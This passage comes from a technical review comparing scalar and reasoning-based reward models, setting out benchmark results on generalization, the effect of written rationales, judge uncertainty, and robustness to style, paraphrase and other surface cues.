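RewardBench is the oldest of these benchmarks. The name of its "Reasoning" category can mislead, because about two-thirds of the category is code. *RM-OPD* (2026) counts 984 coding comparisons and 447 in math. The Chat-Hard category contains adversarial prompts, where the better response may be the less flattering one.

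RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how its response pairs were made. For chat, the benchmark's developers had GPT-4o write a good response and then inserted factual errors to make the bad one. For code and math, they checked correctness automatically. The safety prompts are either harmful requests that a model should refuse or harmless ones that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Each response comes in three styles, from concise to long and heavily formatted, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

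RMB covers a wide range of real-world uses, and part of it requires the reward model to rank the preferred response above all the other candidates. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of responses by GPT-4o and 270 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). The same model writes both responses in a pair, so a judge can't succeed by recognizing the stronger author.

### The same data, two designs

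HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang et al., Nvidia) compares both kinds of model, trained on its human preference data, on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The best scalar model for each benchmark scores 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. The best reasoning model for each scores 84.2% and 75.1%, or 85.5% and 78.6% when scores are averaged over 32 samples.

But those bests come from models trained on different parts of the data. Matching the training data gives a fairer picture (one sample each, in percent):

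| Training data | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, reasoning | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
| English parts | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual part | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |

The reasoning model scores higher in five of the six comparisons, and its lead is largest when the training data includes every part. Oddly, the scalar model scores lower on both benchmarks when trained on the English and multilingual parts together than when trained on the better of the two alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models adapt better to data whose parts reflect different standards.

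The averages don't show that the ranking depends on the type of prompt, though. Of the two models trained on the multilingual part, the reasoning model scores 9.5 points higher on RM-Bench's math prompts and about 8 points higher on code, but 9 points lower on chat (77.2% against 86.2%).

The two designs also started from different models. The scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The team first tried the same model for the reasoning version, without success, then switched to a 49-billion-parameter Nvidia model that could already reason at length. Some of the reasoning version's advantage in math may have come from that starting model.

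### The ranking depends on the benchmark

Published scores show the same pattern on a larger scale. The figures below come from *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A dash means that these papers give no score.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
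| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | – | 73.4 |
| J1, 70B | Reasoning | 93.3 | 82.7 | – | 60.0 |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 14B | Reasoning | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | – |
| Fast-Slow, 8B, label only | Direct-score | 87.5 | 80.3 | – | 65.1 |
| Fast-Slow, 8B, reasons first | Reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | – | 72.4 |
| RightDiff, 8B | Reasoning | 86.1 | 76.1 | – | – |

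INF-ORM scores higher than Branch-and-Rethink on RewardBench but trails it by 15 points on RM-Bench, despite being five times its size. Branch-and-Rethink, the model from *Think Twice*, picks the few criteria that matter most for a given pair, notes possible problems, and then rereads both responses in light of them.

In 2025 a gap like that suggested a limit to what scalar models could do, and Jiao and colleagues wrote that such models "plateau on reasoning tasks." That view is hard to maintain given Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters that comes within about three points of Branch-and-Rethink on RM-Bench and scores higher on RewardBench. Its developers achieved this by using some 20 million preference annotations, according to Wu and colleagues.

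Wu and colleagues' own model, Fast-Slow, has the same base as Skywork-Reward-V2 and can judge either with a single label or after reasoning. When it reasons, it scores almost six points higher than the Skywork model on RM-Bench, but two points lower on RewardBench and one point lower on JudgeBench. They trained it on 20,000 pairs, a thousandth as many as the Skywork model. As in the study of 14 fields, reasoning seems to make up for a shortage of preference data. However, Fast-Slow's base model could already reason, and that ability took plenty of other training.

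Reasoning models don't always beat scalar ones on prompts that have a correct answer, as JudgeBench shows. J1 beats INF-ORM by 12 points on RM-Bench but loses to it by 10 on JudgeBench, although both have 70 billion parameters. The scoring may be partly responsible. J1's 8B version gets 42.0% on JudgeBench, which is worse than guessing and would make sense if a verdict counted only when it stayed the same after the two responses swapped places. That rule wouldn't lower a scalar model's score, because its verdict doesn't depend on the order of the responses.

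Results from November 2026 don't settle whether reasoning reward models judge unfamiliar prompts better. RightDiff lists the differences between two responses, separates the important ones from the superficial ones, and derives its criteria from the important ones. Chen and colleagues report that it surpasses all open-source reward models in average score on RewardBench and RM-Bench. But the scalar models in their comparison are all older, and Skywork-Reward-V2, which uses the same base model, has higher published scores on both benchmarks.

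Model size matters less for reasoning reward models than it did. Jiao and colleagues observed that these models showed clear gains only above 14 billion parameters, and that 7B versions could do worse than weak scalar models. Their own 8B model was already an exception, scoring 85.0% on RM-Bench, and the 4B version of Fast-Slow scores 84.6%.

### Where the gain is

Fast-Slow helps locate the advantage because one model judges the same pairs with and without reasoning. On RM-Bench, reasoning first raises its accuracy from 75.7% to 89.4% on math and from 64.9% to 75.8% on code, but adds just over one point each on chat and safety. The pattern is the same on JudgeBench, where reasoning adds 19 points on logic problems and 13 on coding but slightly lowers accuracy on general knowledge questions, from 62.6% to 61.9%.

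This is roughly what one would expect. A model can check a proof or trace a program by writing out the steps, but writing won't give it a fact it doesn't know, such as the date of a battle.

Even where reasoning helps on average, it makes some correct verdicts wrong. On JudgeBench, it corrected the immediate verdict in 26% of cases and replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one in 18%. Reasoning is also much slower. On one test machine, the 8B model took about 0.12 seconds to give a label and 27 seconds to give a reasoned verdict.

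The evidence that reasoning reward models judge unfamiliar prompts better is strong when the prompt is a problem that can be worked out. The evidence is weak for chat, where the Nvidia data even suggest that they do worse.

### How unfamiliar is a public benchmark?

All these comparisons treat the benchmark as unfamiliar to every model, which is doubtful. Mahan and colleagues found their clearest gain in the Safety category, but Wu and colleagues report that a scalar model of the same size (8B), the first-generation Skywork-Reward based on Llama 3.1, scores 90.8% there and 92.5% on RewardBench overall. It matches the reasoning model's safety score and beats its overall score by more than ten points without producing any reasoning. Skywork's training data include safety prompts from WildGuard, while UltraFeedback consists mostly of general instructions, so safety prompts that were unfamiliar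 to the reasoning model were fairly ordinary for Skywork-Reward.

Newer reasoning models have similar advantages. The training mix for Branch-and-Rethink includes separate sets of code and math preferences, which match categories in the benchmarks.

RewardBench also has flaws, which led Wang and colleagues at Nvidia to abandon it. In its math pairs, the preferred solution puts the final answer in a box and the rejected one puts it after the words "# Answer", so a model can choose correctly from the format alone. (A format cue like this might also explain how a scalar model could score below chance, but that is a guess.) GPT-4 decided which response was better for some Chat-Hard prompts, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. UltraFeedback's labels also come from GPT-4. The best models already score above 95% on RewardBench, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

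A single RewardBench score also combines several kinds of unfamiliarity, so it doesn't show how much worse a model will do on each. Liu and colleagues' survey distinguishes new responses, new questions and new domains, and performance drops by different amounts among them. In one study they cite, a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when random words replaced some of the words in the responses, but only to 70.3% when the prompts were translated into other languages. In another, a model trained to check math generalized well to physics and chemistry but poorly to psychology and history.

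Then there is selection. Developers try many versions and publish the ones that score well, so the benchmark gradually stops being a test of anything unseen. The Nvidia team's two best scalar scores, for instance, belong to two different models out of the nine or so data mixtures they tried. The higher score didn't make for the better teacher, either. When they used these reward models to train a language model, the one with 82.4% on RM-Bench raised its score on Arena Hard, a test with difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 69.8. The one with 79.9% raised it to 87.0. (Each run used prompts from its own reward model's training set, which may account for part of the difference.)

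Finally, the benchmarks on which reasoning models do best contain few questions of taste. JudgeBench has none by design. RM-Bench has only 129 chat prompts, and in each the worse response is worse because of a factual error. Benchmarks of varied preferences are beginning to appear. On one, *RMGAP* (2026), the best of 24 reward models picked the right response in only 70% of pairs.

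## How much of the difference comes from the written reasoning?

A reasoning reward model usually differs from a scalar one in much more than its rationale. If it scores higher on unfamiliar prompts, the written reasons may deserve the credit, but so may anything else in this table:

| What differs | Typical scalar model | Typical reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | An ordinary chat model | Often a model that can already reason at length |
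| Training data | Preference labels, sometimes millions | Fewer labels, often with a stronger model's rationales |
| Training method | Bradley-Terry likelihood | Reinforcement learning on the verdict |
| Output channel | A new linear layer | Text tokens |
| Computation | One reading of each response | Hundreds or thousands of extra tokens, sometimes 32 times over |
| Format | One response at a time | Two or more responses side by side |

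Computation is the hardest of these factors to separate from reasoning, because the model uses it to write the rationale. The others can vary independently of the reasoning, and a few studies have held some of them fixed.

### A text label with no reasons

GRAM is a bare-label model, so it keeps the text output and drops the rationale. As baselines for it, Wang and colleagues trained a plain scalar model and a plain bare-label model on the same preference data, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested the models on held-out pairs, on RewardBench and on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (accuracies in percent):

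| Model | Held-out pairs | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Scalar with an added text-prediction loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Bare label | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The plain bare-label model is 2.5 points worse than the plain scalar model on familiar pairs and 5.9 points better on RewardBench. The 3-billion-parameter versions show nearly the same gaps on these two tests. Neither type of model writes any reasons, so written reasoning can't explain the differences.

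Wang and colleagues suggest that a capable language model overfits easily when it only has to map a response to a number. Predicting a label from an instruction and two responses is a noisier task, and in their view the noise helps the model learn something more general. However, the bare-label model also sees both responses at once, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of predicting a label from the effect of seeing the responses together. Adding a text-prediction loss to the scalar model's training closes more than half of its gap to the bare-label model on RewardBench, which is some evidence that continued language-model training helps. But with the smaller Llama model, the same addition made the scalar model slightly worse.

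GRAM itself adds label smoothing and an earlier training stage, in which the model learns to write two responses to each prompt without being told which is better. These additions bring its lead over the scalar model on RewardBench to 11 points, although it writes no reasons. The reasoning model that Mahan and colleagues trained led their bare-label model by only three points on the same benchmark.

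A reward model's accuracy also depends on what it learned before it was trained on preferences. A reward model trained on 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries, without the extra stage, judged summaries with 56.5% accuracy. Training it first on unlabeled responses unrelated to summarization raised this to 67.4%, and training it first on unlabeled summaries raised it to 74.7%. A reasoning reward model may benefit similarly if it starts from a language model that has had plenty of practice checking solutions.

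### Does text output encourage shallow cues?

One kind of reward model gives a reason to expect the opposite of GRAM's result. An *implicit* reward model has no linear layer and writes no verdict. It scores a response by how much more probable that response has become under the trained language model than under the original one:

$$\text{score} = \beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{response})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{response})}$$

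Implicit reward models score a response by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than a reference model is. They often generalize worse than scalar reward models, even with the same starting model, data and training loss. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to implicit models' heavier reliance on the wording of the responses.

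They work out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other response. For a scalar model whose internal states stay fixed, the change is proportional to

$$h_{\text{new}}\cdot\left(h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

where *h* is the model's internal state after it has read the prompt and a response. The score rises if the new response's state is more closely aligned with the chosen response's state than with the rejected one's. These states tend to encode meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain too.

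For an implicit model, the corresponding expression compares the responses token by token. Each term has a coefficient that is positive when the two tokens match but can be negative when they differ. Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as the chosen one but uses different words. In the simplest case, where every response is one token long, the model never adjusts its output weights for tokens missing from the training responses. Razin and colleagues prove that its accuracy on these tokens stays at 50%, no matter how long it trains.

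Another test of this used statements that a model could agree or disagree with. In training, the preferred responses ended in "yes" or "sure" and the rejected ones in "no" or "never". In testing, the preferred responses used "certainly" or "absolutely" and the rejected ones used "not really" or "nope". The scalar models got every pair right, while the implicit models got about 2% right, far worse than guessing.

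The contrast was smaller with ordinary preference data. After training on UltraFeedback, scalar models judged paraphrased and translated responses with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for implicit models. On math and code, which were new to both, the implicit models did better, with 72.0% accuracy compared with 62.1%. So a model can depend heavily on wording and still be more accurate on new subjects.

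This weakness doesn't seem to carry over to generative judges. An implicit model scores the response's own tokens, whereas a judge that answers "Yes" or "No" uses the same output tokens however the response is worded. Razin and colleagues show that such a judge's score, like a scalar model's, changes mainly through the internal states, and that it handles the "certainly" and "nope" responses perfectly. They don't analyze the training of the rationale itself. Fine-tuning on a teacher's rationales raises the probability of particular wordings, which may bring back some dependence on phrasing.

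### Four designs on one base model

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Peking University and Tencent, July 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison that includes written reasons. It trained four reward models from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 43,201 examples of chat, math, science and code, safety, and adversarial prompts. Before training, it discarded the 40% of the data that small networks could rank most easily from surface features of the text, which should have made it harder for any of the four models to succeed by relying on those features.

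The *scalar* model scores each response separately. The *text-scoring* model reads all the responses to a prompt together, writes a list of criteria, evaluates each response, and writes a score from 0 to 10 for each. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for ranking the responses correctly.

The *multitask* model combines these two. One copy of the language model writes rationales and learns exactly as the text-scoring model does. Another copy, with a linear layer, reads the rationale and outputs its own number at the point where each written score would begin.

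*LatentRM* has the same two parts, but it rewards the copy that writes rationales with the logarithm of the probability that the scalar copy then gives to the correct ranking. If that probability is 0.8 after one rationale and 0.4 after another, the rewards are −0.22 and −0.92, and training favors the first rationale even if the scores written in it are wrong. Averaged over rationales, this reward is the mean of the logs from the earlier discussion of hidden rationales. The team decided against adding another model that would see the correct ranking while writing rationales, partly because it might produce spurious justifications.

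They measured performance on familiar data with *Kendall's tau*, which compares two rankings. It is the share of pairs of responses to a prompt that are in the right order, minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and a random one 0 on average. Four responses make six pairs, so a ranking with five pairs right and one wrong scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The unfamiliar tests were RM-Bench and the Correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), whose questions have checkable answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for these tests.

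| Design | Familiar data (tau) | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Text-scoring, before training | 0.497 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Text-scoring, trained | 0.588 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Multitask | 0.706 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

On familiar data, the trained text-scoring model ranks responses less accurately than the scalar model, which writes nothing. If there are no ties, its tau of 0.588 means it orders about 79% of pairs correctly, compared with 84% for the scalar model and 86% for LatentRM.

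The multitask model makes it possible to estimate the effects of the rationale and the output channel separately. It has a linear layer like the scalar model but also reads a rationale. It learns to write rationales as the text-scoring model does but doesn't rely on the written scores. Subtracting the results gives:

| Change | Familiar data (tau) | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the scalar model a rationale to read | +0.033 | +6.0 | +6.1 |
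| Replace written scores with a linear layer | +0.118 | +0.4 | +7.9 |

On familiar data, the output channel has more than three times the effect of the rationale. On unfamiliar prompts, the rationale adds about six points. That estimate is confounded because the scalar model sees one response at a time, whereas the models with rationales see all the responses, and because the multitask model uses two networks. Each result also comes from a single training run, and LatentRM's lead over the multitask model is so small that another run might reverse it.

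Before any training on preferences, the text-scoring model already beat the trained scalar model on both unfamiliar benchmarks, so some of its advantage did not come from that training. Training then improved its performance on RM-Bench but worsened it on PPE Correctness.

The results by task are uneven (accuracy in percent):

| Task | Scalar | Text-scoring | Multitask | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
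| RM-Bench, chat | 71.9 | 75.0 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| RM-Bench, math | 71.1 | 90.9 | 89.1 | 90.9 |
| RM-Bench, code | 65.0 | 66.4 | 65.9 | 66.8 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 94.8 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 95.1 |
| PPE, general knowledge | 71.0 | 73.0 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| PPE, math | 76.1 | 85.6 | 92.2 | 92.7 |
| PPE, graduate-level science | 58.4 | 59.1 | 69.3 | 70.0 |
| PPE, code | 59.5 | 50.0 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| PPE, instruction following | 64.1 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 55.4 |

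Math accounts for nearly all of the text-scoring model's lead on RM-Bench. But every design that uses a rationale is clearly worse than the scalar model at judging whether a response followed instructions. This is surprising because written reasoning seems well suited to checking a response against a list of requirements, and the paper doesn't explain it.

The team also used each reward model to train the same 4-billion-parameter language model for 100 steps. Another language model, Qwen3.7-plus, then compared the resulting policies' responses, with a correction for length. The policy trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons with the policy trained on the scalar model's scores and 56.9% of those with the original, untrained policy. It won only 52.0% against the multitask model's policy and 51.5% against the text-scoring model's. With about 1,000 comparisons each, chance can easily shift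 these figures by two or three points, so the lead over the scalar model's policy looks real, but the leads over the multitask and text-scoring models' policies may be due to chance. Although the text-scoring model was the worst of the four at ranking familiar responses, the policy it trained did about as well as LatentRM's on prompts from the same sources.

These results seem to conflict with GRAM's, where text output generalized better than a linear layer, but the two models use text output differently. GRAM uses the probability of the token "A", which can take any value between 0 and 1. The text-scoring model writes a number such as 7.9, which loses any information the digits don't express. When LatentRM's written scores put the responses in the wrong order, its linear layer often still ordered them correctly, so its rationales must contain useful information that the written scores leave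 out.

### One rationale can discard doubt

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined this loss directly and found that asking for reasons can make it worse. Suppose a judge scores responses from 1 to 9. For response A, it gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, and for response B, 80% and 20%. The most probable score is 7 for both, so they tie, but the averages are 7.4 and 7.2, which slightly favor A. If the judge first writes that each response is solid with minor gaps, it may then give 7 nearly all the probability both times, and the slight preference for A disappears.

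GPT-4o and three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters each gave verdicts both directly and after a brief explanation. The explanations narrowed the spread of the judges' probabilities. When Llama-3.1-8B scored single responses on RewardBench, the standard deviation of its scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.101 without an explanation and 0.060 with one. For GPT-4o, it fell from 0.103 to 0.039.

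These are the accuracies on RewardBench, in percent, when the team averaged over each judge's probabilities:

| Judge | Scoring one response, with reasons | Without | Choosing between two, with reasons | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

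The small judges score single responses much better without giving reasons, but they need reasons to choose between two. In an intermediate format, the judge saw both responses and scored each. In each of the two scoring formats, accuracy was higher without reasons in 15 of 20 comparisons. Wang and colleagues think that choosing between two responses is harder for a small model, so it gains more from reasoning than it loses by discarding its uncertainty. Scoring both responses may itself serve as a reasoning step, which would explain why that format works fairly well without a rationale.

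In the single-response format, most of the accuracy lost to written reasoning depends on how the verdict is read. Leaving out the reasons raises accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the possible scores are averaged, weighted by their probabilities. The gain is only 1.4 points when the most probable score is used, because that method ignores slight preferences anyway. Without reasons, Llama's most probable scores tied on 35% of the RewardBench pairs, and averaging picked the right response in 69% of those ties.

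This is good evidence against relying on one short rationale from a small judge, but weaker evidence against reasoning in general. The judges wrote a single rationale for each verdict, always choosing the most probable next token, so the uncertainty that the rationale removed was lost. Sampling many rationales and averaging the verdicts, as several of the trained reward models do, can restore that uncertainty because different rationales lead to different scores. The judges also date from 2024 and were not trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

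### Taking the reasons away

In a larger experiment, Feng, Wang and colleagues (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025) told thirteen language models that normally explained their judgments to stop explaining them. The models judged six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six.

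Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and the test measured how often its two verdicts agreed. A judge could score perfectly without being accurate, for example by always preferring the longer answer. Still, the less consistent judges also tended to make more errors on questions with known labels, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

On the easy questions, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent when they stopped explaining. On the hard ones, only seven did. These are the shares of hard pairs with conflicting verdicts, in percent, for some of the judges:

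| Judge | With an explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.4 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7 | 34.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the explanation on hard cases and that the strongest can do without it. The figures only partly support that. GPT-4o-mini was initially among the least consistent judges, yet it improved without the explanation. Qwen3-4B was unaffected, while a much larger model from the same family got far worse. Gemini-2.5-Pro is also a poor test of whether strong models can do without the explanation, because it can reason internally before it answers. Telling it to output only a verdict may remove the visible explanation but not the reasoning.

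### Which verdicts does reasoning change?

Fast-Slow's results on JudgeBench showed that reasoning makes many correct verdicts wrong, as well as correcting wrong ones. The model's accuracy was 65% without reasoning and 72% with reasoning every time, but it would be about 91% if one could use reasoning only where it helps.

The kind of reasoning also matters. *Beyond Length Scaling* describes two kinds of rationale, one of which, depth, involves working out the answer before judging. This can reverse a verdict by supplying information the quick judgment lacked, such as the correct result of a calculation. That fits the large gains in math, both for Fast-Slow and in the LatentRM experiment.

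Breadth (covering many criteria) can keep a judge's standard steady, though it adds no new facts about the responses. Without fixed criteria, a judge may value brevity in one comparison and detail in the next, even on the same question. When Feng and colleagues had judges write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers, conflicting verdicts fell by 16%. Longer reasoning helped less. Raising the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, from low to high improved its consistency only slightly.

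The obvious approach is to reason only when the quick verdict is uncertain. A system can accept a bare label when its probability is close to 0 or 1 and write a rationale when it is close to one half. At Fast-Slow's speeds, reasoning about only a quarter of pairs would cut the average time per verdict from 27 seconds to about 7.

This rule also prevents many correct verdicts from being overturned. But it leaves quick verdicts in place when they are confident and wrong, and misleading responses are likely to produce such verdicts. On the RM-Bench pairs where the worse response has the more attractive style, the scalar model from the LatentRM experiment was right 61.6% of the time and LatentRM 81.3%. On the pairs where style favors the better response, the scalar model was ahead, at 86.7% against 83.5%. Reasoning helped most where style was misleading, but a model that relies on style may not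 be uncertain in those cases.

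## Are they harder to mislead with style and other irrelevant cues?

Reasoning reward models usually judge better than scalar ones when the worse response is longer or more neatly formatted. There is less evidence for other cues, such as fluency or a claim that an expert wrote the response, and much of it compares generative judges only with one another. A judge that relies on such cues does well on ordinary pairs, because good responses often look good too, but does badly when appearance and quality conflict. The tests below use fixed responses, which are less likely to mislead a judge than responses a policy finds by optimization.

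### Style against substance

RM-Bench directly tests whether length and formatting sway a judge, by presenting each response in three styles. The nine comparisons per prompt fall into three groups, as *Patterning in Practice* explains. On the Easy split the better response has the more elaborate style, on Normal the styles match, and on Hard the worse response has the more elaborate style. A judge that always chose the more elaborate response would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard, and would have to guess on Normal.

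The benchmark's own paper, *RM-Bench* (2024), reports that most reward models of the time did no better than chance on Hard. Jiao and colleagues later collected results for many models of both kinds. These are some of them (accuracy in percent):

| Model | Kind | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1), 8B | Scalar | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
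| Nemotron, 340B | Scalar | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| RM-R1, 7B | Reasoning | 79.2 | 71.7 | 59.7 | 19.5 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | Reasoning | 90.7 | 85.3 | 76.3 | 14.4 |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 14B | Reasoning | 92.0 | 88.1 | 77.6 | 14.4 |
| EvalPlanner, 70B | Reasoning | 81.1 | 80.8 | 84.3 | −3.2 |

Nemotron has the highest Hard score of the 15 scalar models on the full list, and 12 of the 13 reasoning models beat it.

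A crude calculation helps to interpret the last column. Suppose a judge follows style on a share *s* of the pairs and judges the content of the rest with accuracy *a*. Then

$$\text{Easy} = s + (1-s)\,a, \qquad \text{Hard} = (1-s)\,a, \qquad \text{Easy} - \text{Hard} = s$$

By this calculation, style determines about 47% of INF-ORM's verdicts and 14% of Branch-and-Rethink's. These figures are rough because real judges probably weigh style and content together.

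Better overall judgment would also raise a model's Hard score, but it can't fully explain these results. The 7B version of RM-R1 is 3 points less accurate than Skywork-Reward on Normal and 10 points less accurate on Easy, but 13 points more accurate on Hard. We would expect this pattern from a judge that gives style less weight. Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off among open reward models generally, with reasoning models ahead on Hard and scalar models ahead on Easy.

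A high Hard score can also come from the opposite bias, a preference for plain responses. SOLAR, an implicit reward model with 10.7 billion parameters, apparently has this bias, since it scores 69.4% on Hard but only 57.5% on Easy. EvalPlanner's scores are much closer to what we would expect from a model that ignores style.

The models in the table differ in their base models and training data, and the scalar ones are mostly older. But the LatentRM experiment, which held the base model and training data constant, showed the same pattern. The gap between Easy and Hard was 25 points for the scalar model and 2 for LatentRM.

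More preference data may help scalar models too. The 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 82.6% on RM-Bench. Even if it scored 95% on both Easy and Normal, it would need about 58% on Hard to reach that average, which is higher than the Hard score of any scalar model on Jiao and colleagues' list.

### How a score comes to depend on format

Bradley-Terry training gives weight to any feature that helps predict which response people chose. Suppose the better-formatted response won 70% of the training pairs, and the model has learned nothing else yet. It can lower its average penalty from 0.69 to 0.61 by adding 0.85 to the score of every well-formatted response, because a score gap of 0.85 corresponds to a 70% probability of being chosen. Later training on content may shrink this bonus but need not remove it. If the bonus remains, a well-formatted wrong answer will beat a plain correct one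 unless the model's score for correctness outweighs it. Formatting is also easy to detect in a single reading, while checking a calculation may take many steps.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) showed in *reWordBench* that reward models can depend strongly on answer format. In RewardBench's math pairs, the format reveals which solution is preferred. When they swapped the two formats and left the solutions otherwise unchanged, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

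In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) looked for formatting cues inside Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution and doesn't predict general preferences. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the features they analyzed as related to reasoning, 80% responded to whitespace, punctuation and special characters rather than mathematical content.

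Across seven language models, process rewards improved ordinary math models but did not help models that reason at length, and sometimes made them worse. The proposed explanation is that the reasoning models' text contains patterns that standard solutions lack.

The 80% figure counts features and doesn't measure their influence on the score, so a few features that track content could matter more than many that track formatting. The study also doesn't compare this model with one that writes reasons, which might have just as many formatting features. Writing out a calculation can produce evidence that outweighs the formatting cue, though the cue is still there.

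### Rewriting text without changing its meaning

A reliable judge should keep its verdict when the same content appears in different words. *reWordBench* applies 28 changes to RewardBench that should not affect the ranking, including paraphrases, typos and renamed variables in code. For example, the ocean prompt from earlier becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea." Seven scalar models and three bare-label models lost similar amounts of accuracy. Giving the verdict as text evidently offers little protection against these changes if no reasoning comes before it.

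*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such changes lowered 26 reward models' confidence in the preferred response. For generative models, confidence was apparently taken from the probability of a label, so this test doesn't involve rationales either. Changes to the responses generally did more damage than noise in the prompts, and the models were more vulnerable on chat and safety than on math and code.

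Their results include Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model used as a judge, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model built on the same base. The figures below are for chat and show the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the changes. A negative figure means confidence rose.

| Change to the responses | Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | Qwen3-8B, label |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.347 | 0.109 |
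| Translation | 0.435 | 0.141 |
| More length | −0.197 | 0.206 |
| Markdown structure | −0.107 | 0.166 |

The scalar model lost more confidence when the wording changed, while the label model lost more when the length or layout changed. The output format may not explain this difference, since only the scalar model had extensive preference training. But a model's confidence can clearly hold steady under one kind of change and drop under another.

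Scalar models can also become more robust without writing anything. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalizes the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently:

$$\alpha\,\bigl(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\bigr)^2$$

Here *r(x, y)* is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, *ỹ* is the paraphrase, and α sets the strength of the penalty. On Chat-Hard, training with this penalty roughly halved the average loss of accuracy across all the changes, from 16.6 points to 8.7, although the model was trained only on paraphrases. Accuracy on the original Chat-Hard pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%.

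Few studies test reasoning models this way, and their results don't consistently favor reasoning. In *RMGAP*, which includes paraphrased prompts, scalar models best balance accuracy and consistency. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) rewords the instructions given to vision-language reward models that score trajectories. In its main comparison, reasoning made both models more sensitive to wording. In further tests, it made GPT-5.1 steadier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less steady. Because both benchmarks reword the prompt, they measure how stable a judge is, not how well it resists an attractive but wrong response.

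### Order, popularity and authority

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested several other cues in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These models have a thinking mode, in which they reason before answering. The team gave them the same judging prompts with the mode on and off, and presented every RewardBench pair in both orders.

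Thinking raised the 4B model's accuracy by about ten points on average. On Chat-Hard, where the worse response is often the more appealing one, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8%. Thinking corrected 22.5% of the verdicts there and changed 4.0% from right to wrong. On the ordinary Chat category, it raised accuracy by only one point.

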